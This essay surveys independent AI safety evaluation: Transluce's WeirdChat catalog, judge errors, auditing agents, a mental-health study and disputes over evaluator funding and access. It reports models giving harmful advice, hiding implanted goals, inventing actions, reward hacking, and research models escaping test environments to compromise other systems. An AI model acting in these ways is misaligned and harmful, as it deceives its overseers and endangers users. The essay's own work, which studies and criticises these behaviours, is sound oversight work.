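Some entries are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, or other models making up a name for the user. Others are alarming. Inkling recommended a grout cleaner to a tired user and then made a sexual advance. Nemotron 3 Ultra, asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, described one in which the friends would injure each other. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a seriously ill user that suicide was the only loving choice because of the cost of care, then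 in the same reply gave a crisis line number and urged the user not to act.

These prompts differ in how much they invite the response. Anybody might ask the question about grout. The user who wanted a ritual asked for something "visceral and physical", and the ill user described the family's finances at length before asking for final advice. Neither of these last two prompts requests anything dangerous, and both replies are serious failures, but the search had steered the model part of the way towards them.

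When the team had access to a model's internals, it evolved prompts step by step towards a chosen behavior. Otherwise, it generated and tested prompts in bulk. Both searches covered only behaviors that appear in reply to a single message, so the catalog leaves out failures that build up over a conversation, as o3's most elaborate inventions did. It also leaves out closed models, though the results from SURF suggest that closed models probably behave strangely too.

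Nobody knows how many behaviors the search missed. Researchers can measure misses only on models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked. The paper's investigator agent did best with black-box tools, which is encouraging for testers who cannot see inside a model. But its success varied with the technique used to implant the behavior, so an investigator's record on one kind of fault is a poor guide to its record on another.

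Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests how much a single search can miss. In a test on a model with a hidden goal, an investigator agent succeeded in only 13% of runs, partly because it stuck to its early guesses. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. Both tests used faults that researchers had planted, and in AuditBench the models were trained not to disclose them, so oddities that arise naturally may be easier to find. Still, 1,300 patterns should count as a minimum, and a model with fewer entries is not necessarily safer.

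### Errors of the judge

Gemma 4 31B judged every response in WeirdChat, using a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behavior. This approach relies on Steinhardt's general argument for automated oversight, that bad behaviors are hard to find but much easier to recognise. He adds that recognising them is not trivial. An early version of WeirdChat's judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm.

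Small errors of this kind matter a lot when the behavior is rare. If one response in 100,000 encourages self-harm and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then among 100,000 responses it will flag about 100 harmless ones and one harmful one. A search that evolves prompts towards high scores makes this worse, because a prompt that fools the judge scores as well as one that brings out the behavior. The propensity bound has the same weakness, since it is a lower bound on what the judge scores, which may not be what the tester cares about.

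To address this, the team had a human reviewer read transcripts that the search had found under a draft rubric and label whether each one really showed the behavior. Where the judge disagreed with the reviewer, an AI agent revised the rubric, and the cycle continued until the two matched consistently. This is a sensible procedure because the reviewers saw the cases in which the search had exploited the draft, though a longer search might still find gaps in the final rubric. The best check would be for people to label a fresh sample of the finished catalog, which anyone can do because the transcripts are public.

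Using Gemma as the judge creates a further problem, because Gemma is also one of the six models under investigation. It may give a kind of bad advice that it also fails to recognise as bad when judging, which would make it look better than the other five. The detailed rubrics reduce this risk by leaving less to Gemma's discretion, but a second judge from another model family would make comparisons between Gemma and the others more convincing.

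### From transcripts to rates

The team then grouped similar prompts into 1,300 patterns. That number depends on how similar prompts had to be to count as one pattern, so it is only a rough measure of how many different things go wrong. To estimate how often each pattern leads to the behavior, the team sampled many new responses from the model. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them. The catalog holds an average of about 135 transcripts per pattern. If the team sampled roughly that many responses for each, a 1% rate is based on one or two responses, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

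A behavior that returns in half of all responses when a prompt is resampled is no accident. But resampling measures f(x), the chance of failure once somebody has sent the prompt. The number of users affected also depends on p(x), how likely users are to send it. A behavior with a rate of 90% may affect nobody if no user ever writes anything similar, while one with a rate of 1% could affect thousands if the prompt is common. Developers are much better placed to estimate p(x), because they can use their own traffic. OpenAI has a method that estimates rates of misbehavior in conversations like those of real users, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when the behavior is rare enough, which is where a targeted search is most useful. A developer could combine the two approaches by counting how often its users send something close to the prompts in WeirdChat.

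Finally, a model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, and each pattern received an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. The ranking helps readers find the striking cases, but it puts surprise and danger on one scale. An unprompted reply in Russian is very surprising but does little harm, while bad medical advice can be dangerous without surprising anyone.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why the models behave in these ways, and they published the catalog partly so that others could find out. Murray and colleagues have shown one way to do this by tracing several failures of Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, to accidental patterns in that data. For most of the models in WeirdChat, developers would first need to release the training data.

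## The case for outside evaluators and the terms of their independence, up to late 2026

Transluce could build WeirdChat without anyone's permission because its six models are free to download. Outsiders can talk to closed models, but they need the developer's help to see the hidden reasoning, the training data or how people really use the model. Transluce's founders, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, make the argument for giving outsiders that help, while Chowdhury's public remarks are mostly about methods and findings.

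### The founders' argument

Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote in Transluce's October 2024 launch letter that companies building AI systems "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because of the conflict with their commercial priorities. Those priorities affect what a company looks for, even when it tests well and is open about what it finds. OpenAI, for example, published the faults in its own benchmark. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of research and policy news, Apollo Research concedes that a developer's own engineers have every advantage with failures they are already trying to fix. Apollo thinks outsiders matter most for the failures a developer has least reason to examine.

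OpenAI agrees with part of this. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, it gives protection against blind spots as one reason to invite outside testers. Transluce's report on o3's invented actions exposed one such blind spot. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more guarded. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves risk assessment to internal teams, with third parties supporting them where appropriate. Both sides find outsiders useful but disagree about who decides when to involve them.

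Steinhardt and Schwettmann also wanted "meaningful public oversight", which requires findings that the public can check. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but argues that nobody outside those labs could discover or verify it. Outsiders can sometimes find traces of such behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists several examples, including AI agents that appear to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. In two of the five entries, though, the investigators could not identify the model or who was running it, which a developer could probably have done from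 its own logs.

Finally, the founders wanted the tools themselves to be open, so that others could test the analysis as well as read the result. One reader who commented on the letter objected that people will game any metric they can get hold of, and that a private testing service would at least know how many times a lab had attempted its test. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports the objection. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* partly addresses it by letting Transluce hold back some of the prompts that break a model, in order to check later whether the developer has really fixed the problem. Openness also weakens investigator agents less than it weakens a fixed list of questions, because the agents write new prompts on every run, though a developer could still train a model against them.

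Other evaluators have taken the opposite approach and kept everything secret. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can read. Google supplied the model, AVERI supplied encrypted prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. According to MINT Research, the protection was imperfect because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. The method protects a test from being gamed, but AVERI gave its results only to Google, so the public learned nothing about the model's safety.

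### The mental-health evaluation

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published the fullest example of its approach, an evaluation of how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It covers 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, from eight developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. An AI played 157 simulated users in more than 50,000 conversations with the models, each about 20 messages long. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had roughly 650, but only about four with each simulated user.

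Automated judges then checked for 14 behaviors. More than 30 clinical experts, from organizations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviors. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce identified the other seven, which are less clear-cut, during the project. The team tested the judges and simulated users with human labels, automated checks and anonymized data about real conversations.

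The older models GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach other people for support. They did worse when a user presented the crisis as a task. Most would still help with a story about suicide, for example, even when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behavior in the same response, urging the user to seek support while also supplying the harmful material.

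The comparison with older models is limited because developers no longer offer those models in their chatbot apps, which may have had extra safeguards. Transluce could test them only through the API, the interface that programmers use. For models still in the apps, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the apps with the API. The apps showed banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. This makes it less likely that the API results for older models are badly misleading, although it doesn't establish how the apps behaved in 2024.

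WeirdChat had not established how likely users were to send any given prompt. For the new evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. The percentages are still not rates among real users, because Transluce designed many of the 157 characters as difficult edge cases. They are better for comparing models because, unlike in real use, every model can be tested with the same characters.

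Other researchers have used much the same design. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes SIM-VAIL, which tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with 30 user profiles. Staff of Microsoft AI and the British government's AI Security Institute co-wrote the study. Concerning behavior was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. SIM-VAIL is far smaller than Transluce's study, but it is a useful check because a separate team used its own simulated users, and the results depend heavily on how an AI plays a person in distress.

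Transluce released its transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and more than a million judgments, so anyone can look for mistakes like the ones WeirdChat's early judge made. Chowdhury wrote in a post about the evaluation that he hoped to see the approach used in other areas of alignment. Schwettmann told Axios that Transluce planned to release the evaluation tools by the end of 2026 and might adapt them to eating disorders, harmful manipulation and political persuasion.

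### Who pays the evaluator

The companies being tested had provided both access and data. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so readers can look for terms that might have constrained it. Readers cannot check how the two companies drew up the patterns from their users' chats. Either company could have made the test easier by supplying patterns that made the simulated users less troubled, though nothing suggests that either did.

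Transluce's funding raises a broader problem. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. The donations were unrestricted and the companies themselves gave nothing, but people at two of the companies Transluce evaluates still provided 38% of its income. Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so this figure would exclude a gift from someone who had just left Anthropic or from an outside investor in the company.

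In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that such ties undermine the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and proposes a test from METR: would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less if METR published every conflict of interest in full?

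By that test, Transluce has a real problem that its safeguards only partly solve. The lab accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control or puts a subject off limits, and it owns no shares in AI developers. It bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems, and it counts the interests of spouses and dependents too. It discloses relevant funding alongside its results. These rules make it hard for a donor or an employee to interfere with a particular report. They do much less about dependence, because a lab can't remove a third of its budget from a project the way it can remove a person, and donors who dislike a report can stop giving without breaking any rule.

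Transluce's published findings show no sign of favouritism. Its report on o3 embarrassed OpenAI on the day of the model's release. Transluce also named Claude Opus 4 among the models that most often reinforced delusions, although Anthropic's employees were by far the larger group of donors. But published findings are a limited check, because they would not show whether Transluce had avoided an awkward subject.

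AVERI has a stricter policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. It is unclear how much of Transluce's 38% this policy would exclude, because the rule may not cover donations from ordinary employees.

### AEF-1

For its mental-health evaluation, Transluce also published a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Under the standard, the developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must publish policies on conflicts of interest and vulnerability disclosure, and a checklist covers specific conflicts. METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio have also adopted the standard. Transluce helped to bring it about, since it founded and chairs the forum, a network of evaluators, according to its *Governance* page.

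Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes gaps in the checklist. The checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or a pending job offer. One co-author of the mental-health report had earlier consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, a model that the report evaluates. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and PNAS goes back 48 months.

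Chowdhury's own career illustrates the omission. He was first author of the report on o3 less than six months after announcing his move from OpenAI. AEF-1 did not exist then, but its employment question would not have revealed his former job, while a rule like that of PNAS would have. There is little reason to suspect bias, since his move was public and the report was unflattering to OpenAI. Former employees are also some of the people best able to test a frontier model, which is a good reason to let them do so, and a line about their past employment is easy to add. AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and Transluce requires its staff to report potential ones. Either rule could already cover a former job, but a specific question would make people less likely to forget to disclose it.

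Bak-Coleman's harder objection is that evaluators hope for future access, and no checklist can deal with that. A developer may not invite back an evaluator that publishes something harsh. Transluce needed the developers' cooperation for the most realistic parts of its mental-health study, and it will need their cooperation again.

### What developers can do themselves

Because outsiders depend this much on developers, it might be simpler for developers to do the work themselves. They know their training data and their users, they can test models nobody else has seen, and they now build similar tools. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher describes a behavior, and one AI agent works out what to look for. Another invents scenarios, including a simulated user and setting. A third plays them out with the target model,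 and a judge model scores the behavior from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Bloom seems to work. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to behave in ten odd ways, one at a time, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered versions from the original. The tenth was told to promote itself, which the original already did about as often. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, Bloom's scores correlated at 0.86 with human ratings of 40 transcripts. The team needed only a few days to build tests of four behaviors, including sycophancy towards delusional users, and ran them on 16 models from several developers.

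Anthropic published the code for Bloom, so openness is not unique to outside labs. But the results depend on choices made by whoever runs it. When GPT-5 ran the conversations instead of Opus 4.1, the measured difference between an altered model and the original fell from about 6 points to 1 for one trait. The choice of model also changed how politically charged the test questions were. Anthropic picked the behaviors and settings and used its own model to judge a group that included its own models. Nothing suggests that it tilted the results, and anyone can rerun Bloom with a different judge. The strongest reason to keep outsiders involved, even when developers' tools are just as good, is that outsiders make these choices again without a product to sell. To do so for unreleased models, they need access from the developer.

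### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, with access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the terms for such work. More than 200 people have signed it, including Steinhardt, Schwettmann and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

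In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories ask for five things:

- Companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as privacy and security.
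- They should have protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- They should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

Donations from a company's employees would not break the first condition, but they make the fourth harder to meet.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce on 13 November 2026, describes six weeks of work at OpenAI, due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. They will have access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, which Transluce could not see when it studied o3. OpenAI will cover the computing costs but pay no fee.

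The terms fall short of the letter in two ways. First, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-level", and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Second, Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models include some of the most important ones to check, and the public will be in the position that Holz describes when it comes to them. The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so the findings will still reach people with some power over the company. Transluce also secured the right to report which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions, which should at least show readers where the gaps are.

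In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of Transluce, METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The choice of Goodfire also illustrates a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, which bars the company under test, but not its competitors, from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, though there is no evidence that it controls the company. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out.

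All of this still depends on developers' goodwill, as does safety testing in general, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Governments have begun to change that. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for models already shown to be comparably safe and for companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

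Illinois has gone further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audits will check whether companies comply with the law, so they may involve little of the open-ended searching that Chowdhury and his colleagues do. Because developers will commission the audits themselves, auditors will also have a reason to keep them happy. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that the industry could pool its money to pay for audits, or that developers could pay their auditors but not choose them.
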